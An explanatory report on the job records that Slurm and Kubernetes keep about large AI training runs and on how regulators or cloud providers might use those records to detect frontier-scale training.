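# What job schedulers record about large AI training runs

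## Schedulers, training runs and why cloud records matter

A job scheduler is software that divides a computing cluster's machines among its users. When a user sends a request, the scheduler finds free machines, starts the work there, and records what ran where, for how long and how it ended. Universities and weather services have run their supercomputers this way for decades, and AI companies now train their largest models with the same kind of software. Governments have considered asking cloud companies to recognise and report very large training runs, and scheduler logs are among the evidence that may already exist.

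### The machines

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). A node is one server, with its own processors, memory and storage. A cluster is a group of nodes connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one problem together. In large AI clusters, each node usually holds eight accelerators.

Meta's Llama Team described such a cluster in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each server held eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, and each rack held two servers. A block of 192 racks had 3,072 GPUs, and eight blocks in one building made a cluster of about 24,000. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on up to 16,384 of those GPUs, or 2,048 servers.

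### From submission to the end of a job

When a scheduler accepts a request for machines, it numbers the request and tracks it as a single job. The user states how many nodes the job needs, what hardware each must have, how long the job may use them and which program to start. The scheduler checks the request against the user's limits and puts it in a queue. Once enough suitable nodes are free and no other job has priority for them, the scheduler allocates them, and a small program on each node starts that node's share of the work.

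The job ends when its program finishes or crashes, when the time limit runs out, when someone cancels it, or when one of its nodes fails. The scheduler then frees the nodes and records the outcome. It may also requeue the job, putting it back in the queue to start again. The scheduler never requires information about what the program computes, so a request for 500 nodes takes the same form whether the program simulates the climate or trains a language model.

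Slurm comes from scientific computing. It runs on many of the world's supercomputers, according to *SLURM*, a guide from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. SchedMD, which develops Slurm, lists three functions: allocating nodes to users for a period, starting and monitoring the work on them, and managing the queue when users want more than the cluster has. A central program, slurmctld, tracks the whole cluster, and a background program, slurmd, runs on every node. A typical Slurm job has a beginning and an end. Slurm's accounting function, which keeps the lasting history of jobs, is optional, so a cluster can run Slurm and retain little record of past jobs.

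Google released Kubernetes in 2014 to run cloud services such as websites, which should stay up indefinitely. Its basic unit is the pod, a piece of running software that sits on one node. An operator declares a desired state, such as forty copies of a web server, and Kubernetes starts pods until the cluster matches it. If a node fails, Kubernetes replaces its pods on other nodes. This works well for independent copies but less well for large-scale training, because a training job's pods can do nothing useful until all of them are running, and the standard scheduler was designed to place pods one at a time. Extensions add pod groups, which are sets of pods that the scheduler places together.

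The two systems do not cover the whole field. Meta scheduled the Llama 3 training with MAST, a scheduler of its own.

### Why one failure stops every machine

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. At each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error, then applies the changes. A large model does not fit on one chip, and one chip would take too long to process the text, so engineers split both the model and the batch across many chips.

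In the main configuration of the Llama 3 run, each copy of the model ran on 128 GPUs. The eight GPUs in a server divided each layer's arithmetic among them, and 16 such groups handled successive layers. Meta ran 128 copies side by side, for a total of 16,384 GPUs. Each copy processed a share of a batch of about 16 million tokens (words or fragments of words). The copies then combined their results so that they all started the next step with the same parameters.

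Engineers call this synchronous training. No accelerator can get far ahead of the others, so one slow chip holds up thousands. At the speeds Meta reported, a step took about six seconds, and more than 16,000 chips had to reach the same point at every step, for weeks. If a chip fails, part of one copy of the model is missing and the exchange of results cannot finish. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says that a single GPU failure "may require a restart of the entire job".

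A checkpoint limits how much work is lost in such a failure. It is a saved copy of the training state: the parameters, the internal values of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the position in the data. After a failure, the training program loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the steps that followed it. If the program saves every *T* minutes and failures come at random moments, each failure delays the run by an average of *T*/2 minutes of repeated work, plus the time to find the fault, replace the node and restart. Saving more often reduces the repeated work, but it pauses the accelerators and strains the storage system. At Meta, checkpoint writes saturated the storage network for short periods.

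The training program saves and loads checkpoints without involving the scheduler. A job that resumes from the day-20 checkpoint can therefore leave the same entries in the scheduler's records as a job that starts training from scratch.

### Attempts, jobs and runs

A run is the whole training of one model and may span many jobs. An attempt is one start of a job, so a job that the scheduler requeues has more than one attempt. The table shows an invented 30-day run and omits the short gaps between jobs.

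| Job | Nodes | Days | Attempts | How the job ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,024 | 1–9 | 3 | Engineers cancelled it to change the training data |
| B | 1,024 | 10–14 | 4 | The program crashed |
| C | 1,024 | 15–16 | 1 | Engineers cancelled it to double the number of nodes |
| D | 2,048 | 17–25 | 3 | Operators cancelled it for maintenance |
| E | 2,048 | 26–30 | 1 | The training finished |

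The 12 attempts, spread over five jobs, were separated by 11 interruptions. An interruption is any event that stops training, whether a fault, maintenance or a deliberate stop. Seven of the 11 appear in the records as requeues of a job that already has a number. The other four appear as the end of one job and the submission of another, which an outsider would have to connect using clues such as the user's name, the job size and the timing. The longest job in these records lasted nine days, so a search for a 30-day job would find nothing.

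### Why governments might want the records

Regulators use the amount of training computation as a rough proxy for how capable, and so how risky, a model may be. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

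If each GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second, the speed Meta reported when using 16,384 GPUs, the invented run performs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, which is above the EU's threshold. Its largest job, D, performs only about 5 × 10²⁴. An inspector who checked each of the five jobs separately would find them all below the threshold and miss that the run as a whole exceeds it.

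Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies should serve as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, much as banks do under money-laundering rules. Frontier training takes so many accelerators that few customers can do it, and many developers rent their machines or depend on a close partner for them. Providers already record what hardware each customer had, and for how long, for billing. They argue that a provider could use such data to estimate how much computation a customer used and for what kind of work, without reading the customer's code or data.

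Those are separate tasks, and estimating the quantity is much easier. It takes little more than the number of accelerators, their peak speed, the hours the customer held them and an assumption about what share of that peak the software reached. The estimate is also an upper limit for any single piece of work, even if nobody knows what the work was. Heim and colleagues calculate that 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. That looks too high, because the same assumptions give about 38,000 if the peak is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the usual figure for 16-bit arithmetic on an H100.

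Recognising the kind of work is harder. Ansari rates providers' metadata and billing records as "currently deployable" for monitoring, but that rating concerns whether the data can be obtained. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open question whether anyone can reliably classify work from the data that providers already collect, particularly when a customer splits it across accounts, clusters or companies.

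In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would have named the customer and disclosed the existence of the training run. Providers would have had 15 days to report from the transaction, or from the time they had "knowledge" of it, and the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) notes that knowledge included awareness that the transaction was highly probable. Under that standard, a provider's own log of 5,000 nodes under one customer's name for two months might well amount to knowledge.

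President Trump revoked the executive order behind this proposal in January 2025, but Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still lists the rule as "processing consultation", a stage it reached in April 2024. The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill that two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

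A binding rule introduced in November 2026 applies regardless of what the machines are doing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop customers from getting around chip export controls by renting computing power in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the test. Exporting or transferring advanced chips requires a licence if the supplier knows that they will go into a data center, or a set of linked ones, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers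 it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 nodes. A provider can apply this test by counting chips and identifying customers. A rule aimed at training runs, as in the 2024 proposal, would require more information from the records.

Scheduler records are relevant to that harder question because they show how a customer divided up the machines, which a rental bill may not show. The provider may not have these records, since some customers run their own scheduler on rented nodes.

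### Four features and two meanings of "distinctive"

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. A frontier training run is a pretraining run at about the largest scale of its time, on thousands of accelerators or more. The way such runs work suggests four features to look for in the records.

Since every accelerator takes part in every step, the scheduler must start all parts of the job together or not at all. Engineers call this gang scheduling, though Slurm's manual also uses that phrase for time-sharing. The runs are also long. At the speed Meta reported, 16,384 GPUs would take about 67 days without a break to perform the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations behind the largest Llama 3 model. Interruptions also force restarts, and Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days. A run may change size too. The invented run did so after day 16, and Llama 3 was trained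 in stages on 8,192 and 16,384 GPUs.

Calling one of these features distinctive can mean that it is rare among all jobs or that it is rare among jobs of the same size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider's records hold a million jobs, that 200 of them used more than 4,000 accelerators, and that 50 of those 200 belonged to frontier training runs. Suppose also that all 200 started on an all-or-nothing basis and almost none of the smaller jobs did. All-or-nothing allocation is then very rare among all jobs, and searching for it raises the share of frontier training from 50 in a million to about one in four. But searching for large jobs would do the same, and because all 200 large jobs have the feature, it can't help distinguish the 50 frontier training jobs from the other 150.

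A feature's value as evidence then depends on the ratio of its frequency in large training jobs to its frequency in other jobs of the same size. A ratio of one doesn't change the odds. If some pattern of restarts were four times as common in the training jobs, the odds that a large job showing it was a training run would rise from 1:3 (25%) to 4:3 (about 57%). That would be good reason to ask the customer a question, but weak grounds for a report to a government. Restarts can also mislead, because any program that needs 2,000 nodes at once will stop when one of them fails, whatever it computes.

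## What Slurm and Kubernetes record about a job

With accounting turned on, Slurm adds an entry to a database each time a job starts and keeps it after the job ends, possibly for years. Kubernetes stores a description of what is running now, and most of it disappears when someone deletes the job.

### The fields of a Slurm record

Administrators read Slurm's history with the command sacct, which queries the accounting database. Its manual, SchedMD's *sacct*, lists more than 120 fields, many of which measure processor, memory and disk use. The table shows the fields that would help someone find a training run.

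| Group | Fields | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | User, Account, JobName | Who ran the job, which project Slurm charged, and a name that the user chose |
| Command | SubmitLine, WorkDir | The full submission command and the directory the job worked in |
| Request | ReqNodes, ReqTRES, Timelimit | The minimum number of nodes and other resources, and the longest permitted duration |
| Allocation | AllocNodes, AllocTRES, NodeList | What the job received, and the name of every node |
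| Times | Submit, Eligible, Start, End | When the job entered the queue, could first have run, started and ended |
| Outcome | State, ExitCode, FailedNode, Restarts | How the job ended, which node's failure stopped it, and how often it restarted |

The TRES in two of these names stands for "trackable resources". By default Slurm tracks processors, memory, nodes, energy and a few other quantities, but not GPUs, according to *slurm.conf*, SchedMD's manual for the main configuration file. Unless an operator adds GPUs to the list, the record of a large training job gives only the number of nodes, and the reader has to check an inventory to learn that each node holds eight GPUs.

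The recorded type of GPU is even less certain. An operator can have Slurm track GPUs in general, particular models of GPU, or both. If the operator tracks only particular models and a user asks for GPUs without naming a model, Slurm may record the wrong one.

The four times separate different kinds of delay. A job may be ineligible because its user set a later start date or made it wait for another job to finish. Once it is eligible, any further wait is for machines or its turn, and Slurm stores that wait in a separate field.

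An exit code is the number a program returns when it stops, and zero conventionally means success. Slurm adds a second number after a colon if a signal from the operating system killed the program.

Since November 2025, Slurm administrators have been able to edit the record of the resources a finished job received, according to SchedMD's *Release Notes for Slurm 25.11*. SchedMD gives the example of adding energy measurements that Slurm did not collect itself, but the ability to edit records matters to anyone who wants to use them as evidence.

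### How Slurm describes the end of a job

Slurm gives every job a state. These eight matter most for training, and the definitions follow the *sacct* manual and SchedMD's *Job State Codes*.

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| COMPLETED | The program finished with exit code zero on all nodes |
| FAILED | The program returned a non-zero exit code, or failed in some other way |
| NODE_FAIL | One or more of the job's nodes failed, and the job ended |
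| CANCELLED | A user or administrator cancelled the job, possibly before it started |
| PREEMPTED | Slurm stopped the job to free its machines for other work |
| TIMEOUT | The job reached its time limit |
| REQUEUED | The job went back into the queue, for example after preemption or at a user's request |
| RESIZING | The job was changing size |

The last two are flags, which Slurm sets in addition to a job's underlying state. When a job has a flag that sacct recognises, sacct prints the flag instead of the state, so a row marked REQUEUED may not show why the job stopped.

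None of the states describes the progress of the training. If engineers program a run to save a checkpoint and exit cleanly at the end of each week, Slurm marks each week's job COMPLETED, even if the training is unfinished. Engineers may cancel a job to pause for maintenance or to abandon the model, and Slurm records both as CANCELLED. It can also record a hardware fault as FAILED instead of NODE_FAIL, because a broken GPU can crash the training program while its node stays in contact with the scheduler.

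### Requeued jobs and the rows that a query hides

By default, Slurm can requeue batch jobs, which run unattended from a script. It may requeue a job after a node fails or a higher-priority job preempts it, and an administrator can also requeue one. After five automatic requeues, the default limit, Slurm holds the job for an administrator.

A requeued job keeps its number but gets a new row in the database. *Job exit with NODE_FAIL and resumed on another node with same ID* (ARC Admins, 2019) shows two such rows from a University of Michigan cluster. The first attempt ran on one node for 5.2 days and ended as NODE_FAIL. The second started on another node 121 seconds later. The first attempt's exit code was zero, so a search for non-zero exit codes would have missed the failure.

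The two-minute gap comes from Slurm, which normally waits 120 seconds before it considers a requeued job again. *Slurm Community Birds-of-a-Feather SC'25* (Auble and Wickberg, 2025) explains this delay. A newer option, expedited requeue, removes the wait, gives the job the highest priority and keeps its healthy nodes free for it. *Slurm CUG 2026* (SchedMD, 2026) describes the option as support for "hero" jobs on unstable nodes. The site has to enable it, and users have to request it for each job. The records of jobs that use it should show attempts that follow one another closely on almost the same list of nodes.

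Without the right options, sacct does not show any of this. In *Node used for job not reflected in sacct*, Jeschonek (2023) asked SchedMD why a node's log contained a job that sacct did not list on that node. Ben Roberts of SchedMD suspected a requeue and reproduced the effect by starting a job on node10, requeuing it, and letting it finish on node11. The default query returned one row, which showed the job as COMPLETED on node11. When he added the duplicates option, sacct also returned a row showing it as REQUEUED on node10.

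By default, sacct shows only the latest attempt of each job number. Slurm also resets the submission time at each requeue, so the visible row looks like a job that someone submitted just after the last failure. The Restarts field counts the earlier attempts even when their rows are hidden, but their dates and nodes appear only with the duplicates option.

Changes in a job's size are easier to see than restarts. Slurm writes a separate record for the job at each size and gives the earlier records the state RESIZING. The default query returns all of these records. An investigator who used only the default query would therefore see a job grow from 512 nodes to 1,024 but miss ten restarts at a constant size.

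Slurm starts numbering again after about 67 million jobs, so a job number does not permanently identify a job. Recent versions also give each row a SLUID, an identifier that changes whenever the job restarts or changes size. A second field, OriginalSLUID, stays the same when the job changes size but changes when the job is requeued. Together with the job number, these fields let an investigator put the rows of one job in order, but they do not connect separate jobs from the same run.

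Slurm bugs have made row counts both too low and too high. SchedMD's *Changes in Slurm 23.11.11* lists a fix for a bug that merged a requeued job's entries when all its nodes failed at once. SchedMD's *Changes in 25.11.5* lists a fix for a bug that wrote extra records. A restart count from an old database is therefore worth checking against the start and end times.

In *Job charge for requeued jobs* (ARC Admins, 2020), the Michigan administrators asked whether a user would pay for the time before a node failed. Jeff DeGraw of SchedMD replied that Slurm counts all the time a job uses, even if it later requeues the job. So if a project's usage total exceeds the sum of its visible jobs, hidden attempts are one possible reason.

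The default query also starts at midnight of the current day, covers only the cluster where it is run and, for ordinary users, returns only their own jobs. Anyone searching for training runs has to override all three defaults.

### How long Slurm keeps its records

If an operator doesn't set up the accounting database, Slurm keeps details of a finished job in memory for 300 seconds by default. Slurm can also log finished jobs to a text file or another database, but an operator has to turn that on.

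Once the database exists, Slurm keeps job records indefinitely unless the operator sets a limit, according to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, the manual for the database service. The manual's sample configuration archives job records, then deletes them from the database 12 months after the jobs end. It deletes usage totals after 24 months and removes records of node outages from the database after one month. Under these settings, an investigator who arrives six months after a run could find the jobs in the database, but might need the archive to find out which nodes were out of service.

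Amazon Web Services offers Slurm as a managed service on rented clusters, and by default the job records last as long as the cluster does, according to AWS's *defaultPurgeTimeInDays*. A customer may have no reason to keep a cluster after a run ends, so the records can be gone within a few months.

### Jobs, pods and pod groups in Kubernetes

Kubernetes stores information as objects, which are entries in the cluster's database. Each object describes something the cluster should run and its current status. The status includes conditions, which are named statements such as "Failed", each with a value, a reason and the time of the last change. When a condition changes, Kubernetes overwrites the old value, so conditions are a poor source of history.

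A Kubernetes Job object specifies how many pods to run and how many must succeed. Its status records the number of active, successful and failed pods, the start and completion times, and whether the Job completed or failed. Every Job belongs to a namespace, a division of the cluster that often corresponds to a team. Unlike a Slurm record, a Job has no standard field for the person who submitted it.

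Each pod object records the node where the pod runs, the software image it started from, and usually the command and the number of accelerators requested. Kubernetes normally allocates GPUs only to pods that request them, so its records don't have the gap found in Slurm's default accounting. The pod's status records its phase (such as Pending, Running, Succeeded or Failed), the exit code of each program that has stopped, and the number of times Kubernetes restarted the program in place.

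In the design introduced in Kubernetes 1.36, a pod group is also an object, and it records the minimum number of pods that must be able to run at once. The timestamp on its PodGroupScheduled condition shows when the group last gained or lost that status. Kubernetes can create the group automatically for a Job with a fixed number of pods.

A pod group is the most explicit record of all-or-nothing scheduling in Kubernetes, but it is still uncommon. Kubernetes (2026) moved pod groups to beta in version 1.37, in September, and added an object that arranges groups in a hierarchy. Kubernetes' *PodGroup API* lists the feature as disabled by default, and Kubernetes' *KEP-5832* (2026) lists 1.39 as the planned stable version. For now, readers can infer little about how a job started from the absence of a pod group.

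A finished Job normally stays in the database until someone deletes it, but its author can set a lifetime after which Kubernetes deletes it automatically. Deleting the Job ordinarily also removes its pods and its automatically created pod group. Finished pods may disappear sooner, because Kubernetes starts to delete them once a cluster has more than 12,500 of them, a limit the operator can change.

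### Events and audit logs

Events are short messages about changes in the cluster, such as Kubernetes placing a pod on a node, failing to find room for it, or losing contact with a machine. They can help reconstruct a failure, but they expire after one hour by default, according to Platform9's *Kubernetes Event Disappears After 60mins*. StarlingX is a cloud platform built on Kubernetes, and its *kubernetes api-server event time to live needs to be increased* reports that an hour is too short to give a clear picture of what happened. A customer report in Red Hat's *Events older than 3 hr are not getting purged automatically in RHOCP4* gives three hours as the default for OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes.

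Operators can keep events longer or copy them to outside storage, but Kubernetes' *Event* describes them as "informative, best-effort, supplemental data" and warns against assuming that events with a given reason always have the same cause. Archived events can support an account of a run, but a missing event does not prove that nothing happened.

An audit log is a better historical source because it records requests by people and programs to create, change or delete objects, and it remains after those objects are deleted. Standard Kubernetes doesn't write an audit log until an operator supplies a policy for what to include. How long the log lasts depends on where the operator sends it.

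At the Metadata level, each line of the Kubernetes audit log gives the time, the user, the action and the object's name, but not the object's contents. The creation of 512 pods would appear as 512 lines, without showing how many accelerators each pod requested or where it ran. More detailed levels include the contents. The human user generally appears only on the line for the Job, because Kubernetes then creates the pods itself.

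### Kueue, Volcano and JobSet

Large clusters often run add-ons for groups of pods, and these leave objects of their own.

Kueue holds jobs until a team's quota has room for them. It creates a Workload object for each job, which is separate from the Kubernetes object of the same name. The Workload's conditions show when Kueue reserved quota for the job, when it admitted the job, and whether it later evicted the job, with a reason such as preemption. Kueue can put the same Workload back in the queue after an eviction. An investigator can use the Workload to get something close to Slurm's submission and start times, though later changes to its conditions overwrite earlier ones.

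Volcano is a batch scheduler with its own Job and pod group types. The status of a Volcano Job includes a phase, such as Pending, Running or Restarting, and a retry count.

JobSet manages several Kubernetes Jobs as one unit. After a failure, it usually deletes all the Jobs in the set, recreates them and adds one to a restart counter, which is the nearest equivalent to Slurm's Restarts field. Deleting the Jobs also removes the failed attempt's pod objects, and with them the list of nodes the attempt used. Slurm would have kept that list in a separate row.

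### One invented job in both systems

In an invented example, a user asks for 512 nodes with eight GPUs each, and the operator has set Slurm to track GPUs. The job starts on 2 March, loses a node on 7 March, restarts with a replacement and finishes on 14 March. The Slurm database would hold two rows for this job.

| Field | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | 48213 | 48213 |
| User / Account | mreyes / lab7 | mreyes / lab7 |
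| JobName | exp17 | exp17 |
| AllocNodes | 512 | 512 |
| GPUs in AllocTRES | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Timelimit | 14 days | 14 days |
| Submit | 2 March, 09:00:00 | 7 March, 03:14:00 |
| Start | 2 March, 11:30:00 | 7 March, 03:16:01 |
| End | 7 March, 03:14:00 | 14 March, 18:40:00 |
| NodeList | n0001–n0512 | n0001–n0206, n0208–n0513 |
| FailedNode | n0207 | None |
| State | NODE_FAIL | COMPLETED |
| ExitCode | 0:0 | 0:0 |
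| Restarts | 0 | 1 |

The default query would return only the second attempt. The first attempt took up about 458,000 accelerator-hours (the number of accelerators multiplied by the hours the job held them) and the second about 751,000, so a total based on the default query would leave out 38% of the accelerator-hours.

Now suppose the same work runs on Kubernetes, with JobSet installed and pod groups enabled. The JobSet contains one Job with 512 pods, one per node. When the node fails, the programs on the other nodes lose contact with it and stop with errors. Kubernetes marks the Job as failed, and JobSet replaces it. The table shows what would remain with default lifetimes.

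| Record | Two hours after the restart | A day after someone deletes the JobSet |
|---|---|---|
| JobSet | Restart count of 1 | Gone |
| Job | The second attempt only | Gone |
| Pod group | A minimum of 512 pods, and the time of the second placement | Gone |
| Pods | 512 pods of the second attempt, with their nodes | Gone |
| Events | Those from the failure have expired | Gone |
| Audit log, if the operator turned it on | Creation and deletion requests from both attempts | The same, plus the final deletion |

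Two hours after the failure, the Kubernetes objects would show that a restart had happened but no longer identify the node that caused it. A day after the deletion, an investigator would have only the audit log or copies the operator had made elsewhere. The Slurm rows would still be in the database, unless the operator had set a shorter retention limit or the database no longer existed.

### What neither system records by default

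Neither system has a standard field for the model, the training data, the purpose of the work or the number of operations.

The text that users write may hint at what a job does. A job name, directory or submission command can include the name of a model, and a Kubernetes pod's record includes the name of its software image. Kubernetes' own example of a training job uses an image called "trainer", which would suggest training but not the kind or purpose. Users choose these names, so a customer can disguise a job by calling it "weather", and many honest users choose uninformative names such as "test".

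Operators can make Slurm keep much better evidence by turning on two settings that are off by default. One stores each batch job's script, and the other stores its environment variables, which are settings that the program can read when it starts. The script and variables often identify the training program and its configuration file. Stored scripts used to accumulate without limit, but Nielsen's *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05* describes new options that let operators delete them separately from the job records. At a site that uses those options, a job's record may remain after its script has been deleted.

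The number of operations also has to come from outside the record. Slurm tracks GPU utilisation when an operator tells it to track GPUs, but utilisation is roughly the share of time a chip was busy, and a busy chip may perform few operations. At 400 trillion operations per second for each GPU, the speed Meta reported for H100s, the invented job's 1.21 million accelerator-hours would be about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's older A100 has about a third of the H100's peak speed. If the nodes held A100s running at the same share of their peak, the total would be about 5.5 × 10²³, but a Slurm record that counted only "GPUs" would look the same.

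## Allocating thousands of accelerators all at once

Gang scheduling keeps a job from holding some of its nodes while it waits for the rest. If at least a stated minimum number of a group's tasks can fit at the same time, the scheduler commits machines to all the tasks that fit and starts them. Otherwise it commits none. In the strict version, called all-or-nothing scheduling, the minimum is the full size of the group.

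### A deadlock on ten nodes

Suppose a cluster has ten free nodes, and jobs A and B each need six. A scheduler that places one task at a time might alternate between the two jobs until each holds five nodes and none are free. Neither job can finish without a sixth node, and neither releases its nodes until it finishes. Both jobs wait forever, while the scheduler's records show a fully occupied cluster.

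An all-or-nothing scheduler considers job A first and allocates it six free nodes. Only four remain, so job B gets none and stays in the queue. Smaller jobs can use the four nodes in the meantime, and B starts when A ends.

A time limit on waiting would also break the deadlock, but not reliably. If both jobs release their nodes at the same moment and retry, they can end up with five nodes each again, a problem called livelock.

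A single job can waste machines in the same way even when no other job is competing for them. In *Workload-Aware Scheduling in Kubernetes 1.36*, helayoty, a Kubernetes developer, gives the example of a training run that needs 512 GPUs, one for each worker. If 400 workers start and 112 stay in the queue, the 400 hold their GPUs without making progress, which wastes 400 GPU-hours every hour.

### Coscheduling and time-sharing

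The idea is older than AI clusters and began as a way to share processors over time. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built an experimental parallel computer called Cm\*. *Parallel Processing the Cm\* Experience* (Segall, 1987) lists coscheduling as a part of Medusa, one of the computer's operating systems. John Ousterhout, who had worked on Medusa, described coscheduling in a 1982 paper. When a program's processes exchange messages often, pausing one soon stalls the rest, because they are waiting for its replies. Ousterhout therefore divided time into slots and tried to give all of a program's processes the same slot, each on its own processor.

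Dror Feitelson and Larry Rudolph studied the approach in the early 1990s under the name gang scheduling. They found that it helped most when the parts of a program had to synchronise frequently. *Dynamic Coscheduling on Workstation Clusters* (Sobalvarro, Pakin and colleagues, 1997) reported that it was by then the most common form of coscheduling on time-shared machines.

In *Flexible CoScheduling*, Frachtenberg, Feitelson and colleagues distinguish gang scheduling from "space slicing", in which a program has its nodes to itself for the whole run. In this older terminology, AI clusters mostly use space slicing. The state of a large training run fills much of the memory on its accelerators, so switching the accelerators between two such runs every few seconds would be impractical.

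The Kubernetes community has since given the term a different meaning. *KEP-4671*, the feature's design document, defines gang scheduling as all-or-nothing scheduling of a set of pods and states that it doesn't imply time-sharing.

Slurm still uses "gang scheduling" in the older sense. Slurm's *Gang Scheduling* describes two or more jobs that are allocated the same resources and take turns, with Slurm suspending one while another runs. Each turn lasts 30 seconds by default, according to SchedMD's *Gang Scheduling*, a later version of the same manual page. Slurm's preemption is built on the same logic, according to Slurm's *Preemption*. The word GANG in a Slurm configuration file therefore doesn't indicate large-scale training, and a cluster that trains frontier models may never use the setting.

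### Closeness and reservations

Gang scheduling controls how many machines a job gets at once, but not where they are. A job could receive 512 nodes at the same instant and still train slowly because half of them are in another building and messages have to travel further. Kubernetes controls how close together the nodes are through a separate setting, a topology constraint, which can require all the pods in a group to run in one zone or rack.

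A reservation sets machines aside for a future period. It can make a simultaneous start easier, because the nodes are already empty when the job arrives, but jobs of any size can use a reservation or start without one. Slurm records the name of any reservation a job used. The Kubernetes project plans to add reservations to its scheduler but has not yet done so.

### How Slurm allocates a multi-node job

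Slurm allocates all the nodes for a multi-node job at once or none at all, so it has no all-or-nothing setting for ordinary jobs. A user who needs 512 nodes submits one request for them, and slurmctld, Slurm's central program, queues it as one job. The job holds no nodes while it waits.

slurmctld goes through the waiting jobs, broadly in order of priority. For each one, it rules out nodes that are busy, out of service or of the wrong type, then checks whether the remaining nodes can satisfy the whole request. If they can't, the job stays in the queue. If they can, slurmctld assigns all 512 nodes to the job in one decision and records one start time.

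After Slurm allocates the nodes, the user's script starts on only one of them. A command in the script, usually srun, then launches the training program on all the nodes. Slurm records each launch as a step under the job, with its own start time. The job's start time is therefore when Slurm allocated the nodes, and the training program may start some minutes later.

A user can also request a range, such as 256 to 512 nodes. Slurm then allocates as many as it can within the range without delaying the job's start.

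On a busy cluster, nodes come free a few at a time. If Slurm gave each one to the next small job, a job that needs 512 nodes might never start. If Slurm instead kept free nodes empty for the large job, and they came free evenly over ten hours, each would sit idle for five hours on average, for a total of 2,560 idle node-hours. Slurm usually handles this with backfill scheduling, in which it estimates when the large job can start and lets a smaller job use the empty nodes only if the smaller job's time limit ends before then.

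### How Kubernetes gained the same ability

The standard Kubernetes scheduler permanently assigns, or "binds", each pod to a node before considering the next pod, so it can start part of a job and leave the rest waiting.

Developers first solved the problem with add-ons outside the standard scheduler. The Kubernetes project lists four: Volcano, Kueue, a coscheduling plugin, and a plugin from the Japanese company Preferred Networks. Volcano places the pods itself, while Kueue admits a job and then normally leaves the choice of nodes to the standard scheduler. Each add-on has its own format for requests, so an investigator looking for all-or-nothing jobs on older clusters has to know which one the operator installed.

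Kubernetes 1.35 added the first built-in support for scheduling pods in groups, as an alpha (experimental) feature. A new object called a Workload described the groups. The scheduler still considered each pod individually, but it kept a group's pods out of the active queue until enough of them existed, and it didn't bind any of them to a node until enough of the others had also found nodes. This prevented partial starts, but two groups could still repeatedly block each other.

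Version 1.36 separated the description of a group from the group itself. A Workload became a template, and the new PodGroup object held the settings and status of one actual group. The earlier design had stored everything in one object, which for a large job might have reached the database's limit of 1.5 megabytes. As Kubernetes explains, the scheduler also began to decide on a group's pods together. With the Job integration turned on, the process works like this:

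1. The Job controller, the program that manages Jobs, creates a Workload, then a PodGroup, then the pods, each of which refers to the group.
2. The scheduler waits until at least the minimum number of pods exists.
3. It takes one snapshot of the cluster and looks for a node for each pod, tentatively reserving the nodes it finds.
4. If enough pods fit, the scheduler binds them. Any pods that did not fit go back to the queue.
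5. If too few fit, the scheduler binds none and drops the tentative reservations. It may evict lower-priority pods from several nodes at once, and it tries the group again later.

For a group of identical pods, which is common in training, the scheduler should find a placement whenever one exists. It may miss one if the pods have different requirements. The scheduler decides to place either the whole group or none of it, but some pods may still not start if a node fails after the snapshot.

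Pod groups reached beta in Kubernetes 1.37, which came out on 26 August 2026, according to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending August 23, 2026* (2026). The Kubernetes project now plans to make them stable in 1.38, although KEP-5832 lists 1.39. Version 1.38 is due on 16 December, according to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 6, 2026* (2026).

Even then, most Jobs will not use gang scheduling automatically. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending October 18, 2026* (2026) reports that the Job integration moves to beta in 1.38 but stays off by default. In 1.36, the integration gave a gang policy to any Job of a suitable fixed shape, but in 1.37 the Job's author has to request one. Otherwise, the Job gets the "basic" policy, which lets pods start separately. An investigator who finds a pod group therefore needs to check its policy before concluding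 that its pods had to start together.

### Minimum counts and groups of groups

A PodGroup with a gang policy has a field called minCount, the *m* of the definition above. In a group of 512 pods with a minCount of 480, none start if only 470 fit. If 500 fit, they start and the other 12 wait. The scheduler won't evict anyone else's pods to make room for the 12 on this first attempt, since the group has met its minimum, but it may on a later attempt.

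The rule applies only when the scheduler places pods. If hardware failures later reduce the group to 400 pods, the scheduler doesn't stop them. Since version 1.37, a user or a controller can change minCount while a job is running, and the new value affects only pods that the scheduler has yet to place. This helps with elastic training, in which machines join or leave during a run. If a Job has a gang policy but no stated minCount, Kubernetes uses the number of pods that the Job runs in parallel as the minimum.

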